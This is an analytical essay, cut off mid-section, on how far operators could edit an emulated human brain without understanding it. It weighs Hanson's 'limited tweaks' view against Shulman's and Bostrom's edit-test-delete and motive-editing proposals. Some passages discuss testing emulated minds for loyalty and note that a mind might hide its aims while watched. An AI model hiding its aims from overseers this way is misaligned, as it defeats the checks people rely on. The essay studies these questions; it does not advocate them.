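# How far an emulated brain could be edited without understanding it

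## What it means to copy a brain without understanding it

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's brain as a computer program. Technicians would scan the brain, model each of its cells and connections, and run all the models together. If the models were accurate enough, the whole would respond to sights, words and problems much as the scanned person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a program an "em". Nobody has made one of a human being, so every claim about one rests on analogy. People have argued since the 1990s about what could be done with one, and one fairly concrete question is how far its operators could change the mind in the program without understanding how it worked.

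Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains how researchers could copy a brain without understanding it. Suppose they learn to recognise the brain's small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and learn how each unit's state changes as signals reach it, but don't learn how the brain is organised at any larger scale. They then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and build the same arrangement in software. Hanson compares this with porting a program, which means moving it to a new machine instead of writing a new version. A programmer who knows the language can port a program line by line without knowing what the program is for.

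The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, gives a more familiar example in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). An emulator of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, reproduces the machine's instruction set and timing. Old games then run on it unmodified, even if the person who wrote the emulator has never played them.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the signal processing of one particular brain closely enough to behave as the scanned person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory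 that the diary omits, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself, or would report that there was none.

Hanson expects cell-by-cell copying to work because brains evolved to process signals reliably. The parts of a cell that carry signals should therefore be fairly well insulated from the rest of its chemistry, so a model could leave most of that chemistry out. Artificial ears already work on this basis.

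Porting software is easier than copying a brain in one respect, because programmers have a manual for the language and neuroscientists are still working out the equivalent for the brain. Hanson also allows for this, and predicts that copies missing important details, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad.

### Two kinds of source code

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who researches the safety of brain-like AI, imagines opening the file of a brain copied this way. The entry for neuron number 782384364 would list codes for the neuron's properties, then the numbers of the neurons it connects to, with more codes for the type of each synapse. Billions of similar entries would follow.

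Byrnes compares this with the file that researchers might write if they had first reverse-engineered the brain, working out what its parts do and why, well enough to redesign them. That file resembles an unusually complicated machine-learning project, and its parts have sensible names such as "value function" (the part that estimates how good a situation is) and "prediction error vector". Much of it would still be unreadable, with the scanned person's experience, beliefs and desires stored in giant tables of numbers, because researchers can understand how a brain learns without understanding what a particular brain has learned.

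A file of numbered neurons is an opaque emulation, meaning its makers know how the small parts behave but not how those parts together produce thoughts, skills or motives. The file's size makes it even harder to understand. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives a range of 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers for an "uncomplicated" model neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the file would hold roughly 9 trillion to 860 trillion numbers, with no labels to show which ones affect patience or arithmetic.

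Byrnes doubts that anyone could get such a file to run properly before understanding it. If that is right, there will never be a working emulation that nobody understands, and much of the debate about editing one is moot. The rest of the argument assumes for now that there could be.

### What the operators could do anyway

People who didn't understand how an emulated brain thinks would still have most of the powers they have over ordinary software. They could pause the emulation, run it faster or slower, save its state at any moment, and launch identical copies from that saved state. Hanson assumed that the hardware would let them cheaply "read out" a brain's current state and "write in" another, which would make backups and copies possible.

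Operators could also start two copies from one saved state, change something in one of them, give both the same task, and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a living volunteer, because someone who comes back for a second dose has already had the first, remembers the test, and slept differently the night before. Experiments on emulations would have nearly perfect controls, which is the best reason to think that operators might make progress without understanding the brain.

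Finally, they could read and overwrite any number in the file. This is probably the least useful of the powers by itself, because they would not know which number to change or what to change it to.

A variant is a copy that differs from its saved state, whether because of an edit, training or experience. Without a theory of how the emulation works, operators have three ways to get variants they prefer.

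- **Global parameter change** means one adjustment applied to every cell or synapse of a kind, much as a drug acts on every receptor of a kind. Models of the fruit fly brain already have a dial like this. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the best-known one, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, gives every neuron identical settings. It takes the strength of each connection from the wiring map and multiplies it by a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. Anyone can turn that constant up and watch what happens.
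- **Selection** means testing many variants, or emulations of many different people, and copying only the best scorers. It alters nobody's brain, only which brains become numerous. A single round of it can find an exceptional mind but cannot build one.
- **Blind search** repeats the cycle with changes added: alter copies more or less at random, test them, keep the winners, alter those, and go on, with no theory of why any change helped. Gains can pile up from round to round, and so can unnoticed harm.

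Hanson described the elements of the last method in 1994, when he wrote about combining crude modification, "like the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture", with repeated runs from the same starting state. He did not advocate this, and he expected that people who understood little about the brain would leave it mostly unchanged.

### Where emulation stands in late 2026

No existing model of any animal is a full emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. They also grade models on how accurate the wiring is, how many cell types they include, how detailed each neuron is, whether connections change with use, and whether they include neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of cells respond. Schons requires four components, and no current model has all of them: a wiring diagram,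 some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and rewiring through experience.

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be an easy animal to emulate. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have completed about ten more wiring diagrams, or connectomes, since publishing the first in 1986. Yet the best recordings follow only about half of the neurons at once. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues rate among the most advanced, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

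One experiment suggests why a complete map of the worm's wiring has not been enough to simulate it. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head directly and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some signalling between neurons bypasses the synapses. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, the small molecules that probably account for much of this signalling.

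Researchers have made the most progress with the fruit fly. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 researchers published the first complete map of a male's central nervous system, according to a report for a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). That map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the muscles. Computing power is no obstacle at this scale. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation that runs all 166,700 mapped neurons on a home computer, faster than real time.

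Some of these models' predictions hold in real flies. *Connectomics 2.0*, a 2025 article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes a simulation in which artificial taste signals activated neurons known to help extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When experimenters silenced those neurons in living flies, the behaviour stopped. The article also notes that the maps lack electrical synapses and any record of how connections change with experience. The second gap matters for editing because a model cannot be trained without learning rules, which govern how a brain's connections change over seconds to days.

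In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to Eon's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from a fly's brain, but only a handful of them steer the simulated body, through links that the team partly chose by hand.

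The sharpest reply came from the University of Washington. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the result walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking plainly owed little to how faithfully the worm's brain had been copied. The Carboncopies Foundation concludes that testers must compare a model's internal activity with the living animal's, because a body model that can already walk will hide a brain model's errors. Operators who judged an edited emulation only by its performance could likewise easily miss what they had broken.

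A model shown at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026 comes closer to that standard. As 许 reports, the team linked a fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When the digital fly turned left or right, a group of neurons running from brain to nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies. When the team activated those neurons while the digital fly was walking straight, it turned. This was an edit of a sort, but it relied on knowing which neurons to activate.

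Work on larger brains is a long way behind. The biggest dense map of mouse wiring covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest regional model mentioned in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) has 230,000 neurons. Researchers have imaged a similar volume of human brain and fully checked 104 of its neurons.

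One apparent exception is a 2024 simulation by a team at Fudan University, which ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. It has about as many neurons as a human brain but almost none of the content. Schons points out that the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of an author's brain and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

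Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated differ by most of a century. Schons expects convincing models of brains the size of a fly's within three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will speed this up much, since the slow steps involve handling tissue.

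In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists when the brains of different species would be emulated (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). The median dates were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human. Only about one in thirteen of those invited replied, and they answered before the past two years of progress. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that an emulation could be built from the structure of a preserved brain alone.

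The two forecasts concern somewhat different kinds of emulation. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic, without any particular person's memories. Hanson means a copy of one person, which is harder to make but easier to check after an edit because it can be compared with the original.

### The question in exact form

Suppose someone has an emulation of one person and a saved state to launch copies from. They can pause, copy, rerun, read and overwrite the emulation, but they have no theory of how it thinks. Which of the three kinds of edit would change a measurable trait, such as reasoning, stamina or willingness to obey? How large a change could they get, and what would the copy lose as a result?

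The natural way to measure the size of an edit is against the human range, the spread of a trait among people who have lived, in standard deviations from the average. If a trait has a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average, and about one in 30,000 is more than four above. An edit that moved an average person up by two standard deviations would be remarkable, but the result would still be a familiar kind of person. Beyond five or six standard deviations, there is hardly anyone to compare the result with.

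An edit has damaged the copy if the copy does worse than an unedited one started from the same saved state, whether in memory, mood, judgement or staying sane for a year. Byrnes describes the worst possibility for an editor, a file that runs perfectly but "mostly just breaks" when anyone changes random bits of it.

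## The view that only small tweaks would work

Hanson (2016) assumes in *The Age of Em* that people will still understand brains poorly when emulation arrives, and that emulations therefore "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". He expects operators to find useful edits, but he doesn't expect those edits together to produce a new kind of mind. The book predicts the economy of a world where emulated people do most of the work, and much of the prediction depends on this assumption. If employers could redesign their workers, what economists and psychologists know about human beings would be of little use in predicting how those workers behaved.

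### What counts as a tweak

Hanson contrasts tweaking an emulation with reorganising it. Reorganising means rearranging, removing or adding parts. A tweak leaves the same parts doing the same jobs, some more strongly or weakly than before. Most global parameter changes would be tweaks, including the drug-like changes that Hanson imagined in 1994.

Hanson's clearest example is a tweak that reduces sexual desire. In a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes, he reasons that sex takes up time and attention, that emulations don't need it to reproduce, and that they would live in a very competitive world. They might therefore look for "mind tweaks that produce effects analogous to castration", perhaps with an on-off switch that the emulation controls. He thinks such a tweak might greatly weaken the desire for sex and romantic bonds without reducing productivity.

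This tweak only turns down a desire that the scanned person already had, which doctors can do today without knowing how the desire works. The reviewer, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil has the same effect. He compares tweaking to changing the background colour of a web page, which most people can do by experimenting with the code, without knowing the language.

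Hanson is less definite about how much tweaks could achieve in total. In *Variations*, the chapter on how the emulation economy would change over time, he predicts a burst of exploration at the start. After that, he expects that the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly "but perhaps does not add much value". His caution is reasonable, because the software argument behind his view is about which edits are possible and can't be used to calculate how large their effects would be.

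### Why a thousand tweaks would matter

Hanson puts a number on tweaks only in his argument about wages. If only one emulation can do a certain job well, whoever controls the copying of that emulation can charge a high price for its work, however cheap the copies are to run. Rivals bring the price down, and they can come from scanning more people or from finding tweaks that make existing emulations better at the job. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing and 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

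A thousand scanned people and a thousand possible tweaks would give a million possible workers with one tweak each, and about 500 million with two, although many pairs of tweaks would presumably clash. Hanson's post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes employers searching for the most productive combinations of people, tweaks, training methods and work habits.

Very small advantages would decide this contest. In another post, *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates how far ahead the best "clan" (all the copies of one person) would be. He assumes that clans would differ in productivity as people do and that a 70-hour week gets the most work out of them. The best clan could then take about 20 more minutes of leisure a day, or two minutes per working hour, before the runner-up undercut it. He calls this an underestimate, but even double that would put the leader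 only a few per cent ahead. A tweak worth 3 or 4 per cent could decide whose copies filled millions of jobs.

So a thousand tweaks could transform the labour market even if each moved a person by a small fraction of a standard deviation. Hanson's wage argument doesn't require anyone to leave the human range. His "limited set" is limited in what each tweak can do, but he accepts that the set could be large.

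### The argument from old software

Hanson argues that reorganising an emulated brain would fail, and he supports this with a comparison to old computer programs. In the email thread *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asks his opponent to imagine receiving dozens of decades-old financial programs that all do similar jobs. The source code that programmers wrote, with its readable names and comments, is lost. Only the object code remains, which is the machine instructions that a computer runs. As with an opaque emulation, people could run these programs without knowing which bits to change. Hanson thinks it would be very hard to build one clean, general financial system from them, and hard for the same reason to build a "generic" brain from a set of scanned ones.

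Even an editor with a good guess about which bit to change has to deal with how the parts depend on each other. Programmers try to make software modular by limiting the dependencies between parts, so that a change in one place doesn't force changes everywhere else. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a later essay on his blog, Hanson argues that brains are less modular than the software people write. They have identifiable parts, but the connections are dense everywhere, and evolution never separated memory from processing, or learning from doing. If the same synapses both store a memory and do the thinking, nobody can change the memory and leave the thinking alone, the way a programmer can swap a program's data without changing its instructions.

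Hanson's other worry is software rot. As programmers keep adapting a system to new conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change, until it is easier to rewrite than to patch. They can slow this by refactoring (reorganising the code without changing what it does), but in the 2016 thread Hanson called that very hard and only partly successful. He expects something similar to happen to minds. Brains grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, and he predicts that after a few centuries of experience an emulation would lose out to younger ones and have to retire.

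In a blog post, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes the idea that software rots. He argues that Oracle's database is far more flexible than it ever was, and that the parts of the Java language dating from 1998 have improved with each update. He does grant that a more complex program is harder to modify. His examples are good, but Oracle has the source code and engineers who understand it. Operators of an opaque emulation have neither, so the examples mostly show that software can stay flexible when the people changing it understand it.

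In a later essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that refactoring, though laborious, is often worth the effort. He also sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that people use to learn, and finds it mainly in what they learn over a lifetime. Operators could escape that kind of rot by going back to an earlier saved state, but they would have to train the copy again. Rot is therefore a weak reason to expect editing to fail, and the software argument depends mostly on the tangle.

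Software may also be the wrong comparison. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, who work on the foundations of cognitive science, argue that people reverse engineer a substance, such as a drug, differently from a computer, and that one can't safely reason from the first task to the second. Hanson's comparison treats the brain as a computer, but his tweaks come largely from experience with drugs, which people discovered mostly by swallowing things and seeing what happened. That experience suggests that crude changes to a tangled system can be useful, and old financial programs offer few similar examples.

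Brains also break less easily than programs, which a single wrong bit can crash. The economist James Miller notes in *Singularity Rising* that someone can survive a blow to the head, a parasitic infection or a change of temperature and still think much as before. But he adds that evolution could not have protected brains against the changes that copying might introduce. An edit that resembles a fever or a surge of hormones is therefore more likely to work than one with no natural counterpart, such as doubling the strength of one type of synapse in one layer of cortex.

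### The exchange with Smigrodzki

In March and June 2016, Hanson argued on a transhumanist mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought that brains differ from old software in ways that would make them much easier to edit. Smigrodzki had spent a few years trying, without success, to find genes that wire up one part of the brain.

Smigrodzki's main point was that programmers write financial software in detail, whereas a brain organises itself. A few principles, acting on generic hardware and experience, produce all of the brain's detailed structure, including memories, and they contain far less information than that structure. In March, Smigrodzki (2016) had guessed in *sciam blog article* that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might take as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic code. Engineers who learned the principles could build a generic human mind without decoding any particular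 person's brain.

Hanson answered that some software learns too. If the old programs did statistical analysis instead of accounting, someone with only the object code would be just as stuck. He added that Smigrodzki didn't know that the principles were few, or that they would work without masses of other detail. Hanson's argument is stronger for an opaque emulation. Even a few principles can be hard to work out from the brain they produce, and an emulation is opaque because its makers haven't worked them out. Smigrodzki described how the makers could come to understand the emulation, but the question here is what they could do before then.

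They also disagreed about modularity. Smigrodzki pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes and some software to move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. He took this as evidence that the brain divides into useful parts, and predicted that editors would be able to keep an emulation's important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". Hanson replied that one such result didn't show brains to be more modular than most software, and he called the rest wishful thinking. Hanson seems right, because the interface picks up a signal on its way out of the brain and replaces the later stages with something cruder. That doesn't help anyone separate a memory from a bad habit at an earlier stage.

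Smigrodzki made a stronger point when he said that emulations would be "minor variations on a theme", while old programs come in many languages and designs. Hanson replied that the different parts of the brain might not all share one "language", but Smigrodzki's point depends only on brains being alike from person to person. The same drug calms most anxious patients because their brains share a design. A tweak that worked on one emulation would likewise be a sensible first guess for the next, so good tweaks should spread widely. This similarity would not make reorganising a brain any easier, though, since a thousand brains of the same design could all be tangled in the same way.

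Smigrodzki also gave a reason to think that the set of tweaks looks small partly because searching for them is slow. A neuroscientist needs between six months and a couple of years to alter a mouse and read out the effect, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. Smigrodzki expected neuroscience to stay slow until researchers could run neural circuits on computers, which a working emulation would let them do. Hanson doesn't seem to have answered this, and it is probably the most serious problem for his view, because faster experiments might soon reveal many more tweaks.

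Smigrodzki and Hanson nearly agreed about the lower parts of the brain. Smigrodzki accepted that the midbrain and everything below it are "spaghetti-like" and largely fixed by genes. He thought this hardly mattered, because intelligence comes from the cortex and a few nearby structures, and he believed the cortex runs one fairly uniform procedure. Hanson replied that even a small, complicated part might take a long time to replace.

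However, much of human motivation depends on those lower parts. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan that emulations would inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans" (Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*). Tsvi Benson-Tilsen similarly writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that structures beneath the cortex are "especially value-laden", and that their physiology varies more than the cortex's does, so modelling them accurately would take much more work. If he and Smigrodzki are right, making an emulation more obedient would mean editing the most tangled parts of the brain.

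Yet the sex tweak acts on such an old drive, and it is the most likely to work of all the edits Hanson discusses. Apparently people can weaken a drive without understanding how the brain produces it, though they would need that understanding to replace it with a different one.

### Why evolution hasn't made the improvement already

A second argument supports a conclusion similar to Hanson's without mentioning software. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, stated it as a law: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The essay is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

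As Benson-Tilsen explains the reasoning, a change that evolution could have made to the human brain but didn't must be neutral or harmful for fitness, meaning how well a person's genes spread. If the change also raises intelligence, and intelligence is an advantage when everything else is equal, then the change must have some drawback that cancels the gain. The only alternative is that evolution couldn't have made the change.

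People who edit an emulated brain without understanding it are mostly limited to changes that evolution could also have made. One mutation can alter how much of a receptor every cell makes, and a global parameter change does much the same. If an extra 10 per cent of some receptor made everyone cleverer with no drawbacks, the mutation would probably have spread long ago. There are far more changes that evolution couldn't have made, such as rewiring thousands of chosen synapses at once, but nearly all of them must be harmful, and an operator with no theory can't pick out the good ones.

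Yudkowsky later extended the argument to series of changes. Every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. One change may do no harm, but each further change takes the brain further from the conditions in which its parts work, until it can tolerate no more. If each change had an independent 95 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that 20 changes were all harmless would be only 36 per cent, and Yudkowsky argues that the odds would get worse as changes accumulated.

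Saving the emulation's state after each change makes a failed change much less serious. If the fifth change fails, an operator can go back to the state saved after the fourth and try something else. The failure still wastes computing time, and the failed copy may have suffered. But the first four changes will still have used up some of the brain's tolerance for change, and going back only helps if somebody notices the damage.

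Hanson used the same kind of reasoning against Alexander, who feared that employers would use simulated stimulants to keep emulated workers' minds from ever wandering. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human habits and brain modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to remove them. He argued that breaks make workers more productive, apparently regardless of their motivation, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. He added that love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that emulations might switch them off without harming their work.

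### Which exceptions apply to an emulation

Defenders of Algernon's law acknowledge that it has exceptions. In 2009, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg sorted them into trade-offs that have changed since humans evolved, goals that differ from what evolution selected for, and designs that evolution couldn't reach. Benson-Tilsen gives a similar but longer list. Some of these exceptions would help an emulation greatly, and others hardly at all.

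The most obvious advantage of editing an emulated brain is that the changes can't harm a body. A change that made the brain burn more energy could have starved an ancestor in a bad winter, but an emulation runs on electricity that its owner pays for. It also has no heart or liver for a drug to damage. Tweaks whose only drawback was hunger, heat or poisoning would become usable, and evolution probably rejected some tweaks of this kind.

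An emulation is also free of the limits that the skull and birth canal place on brain size, but a bigger brain needs more than room. Someone adding neurons to a copy of an adult's brain must decide what to connect them to, and a file of numbered neurons doesn't contain that information. A child's brain forms these connections as it grows, but the scanned brain finished growing years ago. If Smigrodzki is right that the cortex runs one uniform procedure, and if the emulation's learning rules work, extra cortex might wire itself in. That would be a real reorganisation achieved without understanding, which Hanson assumes can't happen, but it is very uncertain whether both conditions hold.

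Other trade-offs come from how the brain handles signals, not from the body. A person who concentrates harder notices less of what is going on elsewhere, and a memory that changes easily is also easy to overwrite. An accurate emulation would copy these trade-offs, and unlimited electricity would not remove them.

Operators could get round some of these limits by running copies only briefly. Evolution had to produce a brain that would work for decades, in situations as different as hunting and illness. It could provide a few temporary settings, such as the rush of adrenaline, but not a separate one for each task. Hanson expects short-lived copies called "spurs" to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often on jobs that take about an hour of the copy's subjective time. A tweak that would ruin someone over a month might be worth a great deal to an employer for that hour, because the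 copy ends before the harm shows. This unpleasant exception isn't on Benson-Tilsen's list, but it may be the most important one for emulations.

Operators may also benefit from changes that reduce reproductive success. They could give up fertility, and might well give up caution, for steadier work. The sex tweak looks feasible because natural selection would have removed it at once, so its failure to spread isn't evidence that it wouldn't work. The same is true of other losses of motive. On this argument, people who edit a brain without understanding it should find it easier to weaken motives that evolution protected than to raise abilities that it already favoured.

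The other items on the list would help the operators less. Benson-Tilsen suggests selecting more strongly than evolution did, to remove more of the slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries. By the time a brain is scanned, those mutations have already affected its development, so the selection has to happen earlier, when someone chooses whose brain to copy. He also hopes for better designs than evolution's, but the operators lack the understanding to create them. He classes emulation among the methods in which people would have to work out for themselves what makes a brain smarter, since they can copy a brain without learning this.

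Companies would have a financial incentive to keep looking for improvements. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson that a company would always prefer an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing, and that one such improvement could let a single emulation's copies take over an industry. Hanson's own account of wages gives this objection some support. Where pay is close to the cost of hardware, a 10 per cent saving on hardware is worth nearly 10 per cent of the wage, which is more than the lead he gives the best clan. Someone could achieve that saving by finding a part of the emulation to leave out, without making the mind any better.

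## The view that crude edits and copying together would go far

In 1994 Hanson mentioned a method, crude modification combined with reruns from one saved state, that could change emulated people much faster than a few tweaks would. He was writing about values, meaning all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions, and he expected most of the change to come from selection. Investors would lend money to capable people who were willing to be copied and to work for very little, and those people would soon make up most of the population. After that, values could change only as fast as individuals changed with age or under extreme conditions, though crude modification might speed this up.

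Hanson thought that if such experiments worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them". But he suspected that nobody would need them, because ordinary people's values are varied and flexible enough to meet the demand. In support, he claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and he expected an emulation with a million copies to try even harder to be different. Even if he is right about twins, the example only shows that copies would drift apart, not that they would change in the particular direction employers would want.

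The 1994 passage doesn't claim that crude edits would make anyone cleverer. Carl Shulman made that argument sixteen years later.

### Edit, test, delete

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) is mainly about groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman argues that such groups would outcompete other emulations, partly because their members would allow experiments on themselves.

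Some of the gains he describes need no editing. Operators could save a worker's state regularly, find its most productive moment, and launch a copy from that moment whenever a short job came in. People's output varies so much with tiredness, boredom and distraction that this might multiply productivity several times for jobs of less than an hour. But the operators would get this gain only once, because no copy would start in a better state than the original's best.

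To get gains that build on each other, operators would have to change the copies. In Shulman's account, they would first teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could then do the same with the brain itself, altering the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes without knowing in advance which changes would help. Shulman expects most of these trials to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Occasionally one would make it more productive, and the operators would copy the improved emulation and continue from there.

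Some of the interventions he lists are easier to imitate than others. A drug is the simplest, since it corresponds to changing a parameter throughout the emulation. An operator could imitate surgery by switching off a region or cutting its connections and, unlike a surgeon, could undo this by restarting the copy. Genetic changes are harder, because software could imitate a different gene's effects in an adult's cells but couldn't supply the wiring that the gene would have produced in childhood.

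### Why the argument depends on deletion and restarts

Suppose that one crude edit in a thousand makes a mind better at its job and the other 999 do harm. As a medical treatment this would be monstrous, and also useless, since doctors couldn't pass the one patient's improvement on to anybody else. With emulations, the operators could delete the 999 and make a million copies of the one that improved, so they would care about the best result and hardly at all about the average. They could also check the improvement by making the same edit to a fresh copy and seeing whether it helped again.

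Shulman calls the ability to delete failures essential, because each failure occupies computing power that the next trial needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical essay from 2026, estimates that one early emulation would require about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour, and the emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of a copy's subjective time would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000. Testing a thousand variants for a subjective hour each would cost $8 million to $40 million, which a large company could afford. Running a single copy for a subjective year would cost between $70 million and $350 million.

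The essay also estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations at once, so Shulman's millions of copies would not be possible until hardware was much cheaper. Shulman and Hanson both write about a world where emulations are already cheap.

The need for long tests is a serious problem, because some of the worst damage would probably appear slowly. The essay argues that the fast signalling in a brain is fairly robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The learning rules seem much more sensitive to small molecular changes. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem like the same person at first, then change in personality and emotional control, as someone might after taking a drug for years. The essay discusses mistakes in building an emulation, but a deliberate edit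 could have the same effect, so a variant that did very well in a one-hour test might be in a terrible state six months later.

This matters less for spurs, which end before slow damage can show. At early computing prices, Shulman's method looks best suited to producing short-lived specialists. Breeding improved people who could be trusted with a career would require much cheaper computing.

The copies would also have to tolerate this treatment. Shulman points to a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might regard being deleted, while a copy from last night carries on, as no worse than forgetting an evening. But deleting a copy doesn't undo what it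 went through, such as a week of psychosis before anyone stopped the test, and by Shulman's estimate most trials would end in impairment or illness. Hanson noted in 1994 that torturing an emulated mind would leave no direct physical evidence.

Somebody would also have to pay for the failures. If an improved emulation copied itself freely, wages would fall, and the people who had financed the search would earn little from it. Shulman thinks patents and copyright would be hard to enforce against piracy on this scale. Copies that were loyal to each other could agree to limit their numbers, which is one reason he expects such groups to do most of the experimenting.

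Some people expect emulations to be even easier to change than Shulman does. The person who started the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that unmodified emulations would hardly have time to matter. Engineers could make any group of neurons fire at any time. They could also change what the emulation found pleasant or painful by setting the number of receptors on each cell, including in patterns that genes never produce. They could run "tens of thousands or billions of experiments" very cheaply, and employers would prefer the altered versions.

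The claim that experiments would take little computing is much more plausible for a simulated patch of tissue than for a whole mind. A patch needs only a tiny fraction as much, but it has no moods, motives or job performance to test.

### Editing what an emulation wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) thinks operators could also edit moods and motives. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he argues that nobody could judge how happy emulated workers were from their living conditions, because their owners could easily adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Competition would push owners towards whichever mood produced the most work. That might be joyful eagerness or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes, and Bostrom says nobody knows which.

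Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom applies the idea to lasting goals and calls it "emulation modulation". He considers it extremely difficult for programmers to give values to an AI built from scratch. An emulation would start with the values of the person scanned, so the operators would only need to adjust them. Drugs can already change people's motives a little, and he expects emulation to allow more precise changes, because experiments would be better controlled and every part of the brain would be "directly addressable". Direct access would be less helpful with an opaque emulation, because the operators wouldn't know which parts affected, say, honesty.

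Emulations might even want such edits. Shulman imagines somebody who cares only about their own future selves and is about to split into two copies. If they care equally about both, they will probably do best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself, so they have a reason to edit themselves this way before they split.

A change in motives is harder to test than a change in skill, because a copy can fake loyalty more easily than a correct answer in mathematics. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software, though observing software that nobody understands wouldn't reveal much. Staged situations are more promising. Operators could offer the same copy a bribe a hundred times, varying the details, and it would remember none of the earlier offers.

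Bostrom adds a kind of peer review, in which operators would first give an edit to a few copies and a panel of unedited copies would study them. The other copies would get the edit only if the panel was satisfied. The panel would be good judges in one respect, since they would know very well what the edited copies used to be like. But Bostrom points out that people can validate a test only on minds with abilities that already exist, and here they would be using it on cleverer ones. A human-level mind might also hide its aims for as long as it thought someone was watching.

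Randal Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, agrees that full access to an emulated brain would let people make gradual, tentative changes to its abilities and even to what it finds rewarding. But he suspects that human intelligence depends on a finely tuned balance, so most changes could endanger survival. He worries especially that minds that can alter their own rewards and have no fixed drives left might become passive or kill themselves. These concerns fit Shulman's expectation that most trials would fail, and they are a good reason to make small changes.

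### Emulations that run the search themselves

A bolder proposal is for the emulations themselves to run a blind search on copies of their own brains and select for general intelligence. Supporters accept that the average change would do harm, and that selecting for intelligence in a brain nobody understands would probably change its values.

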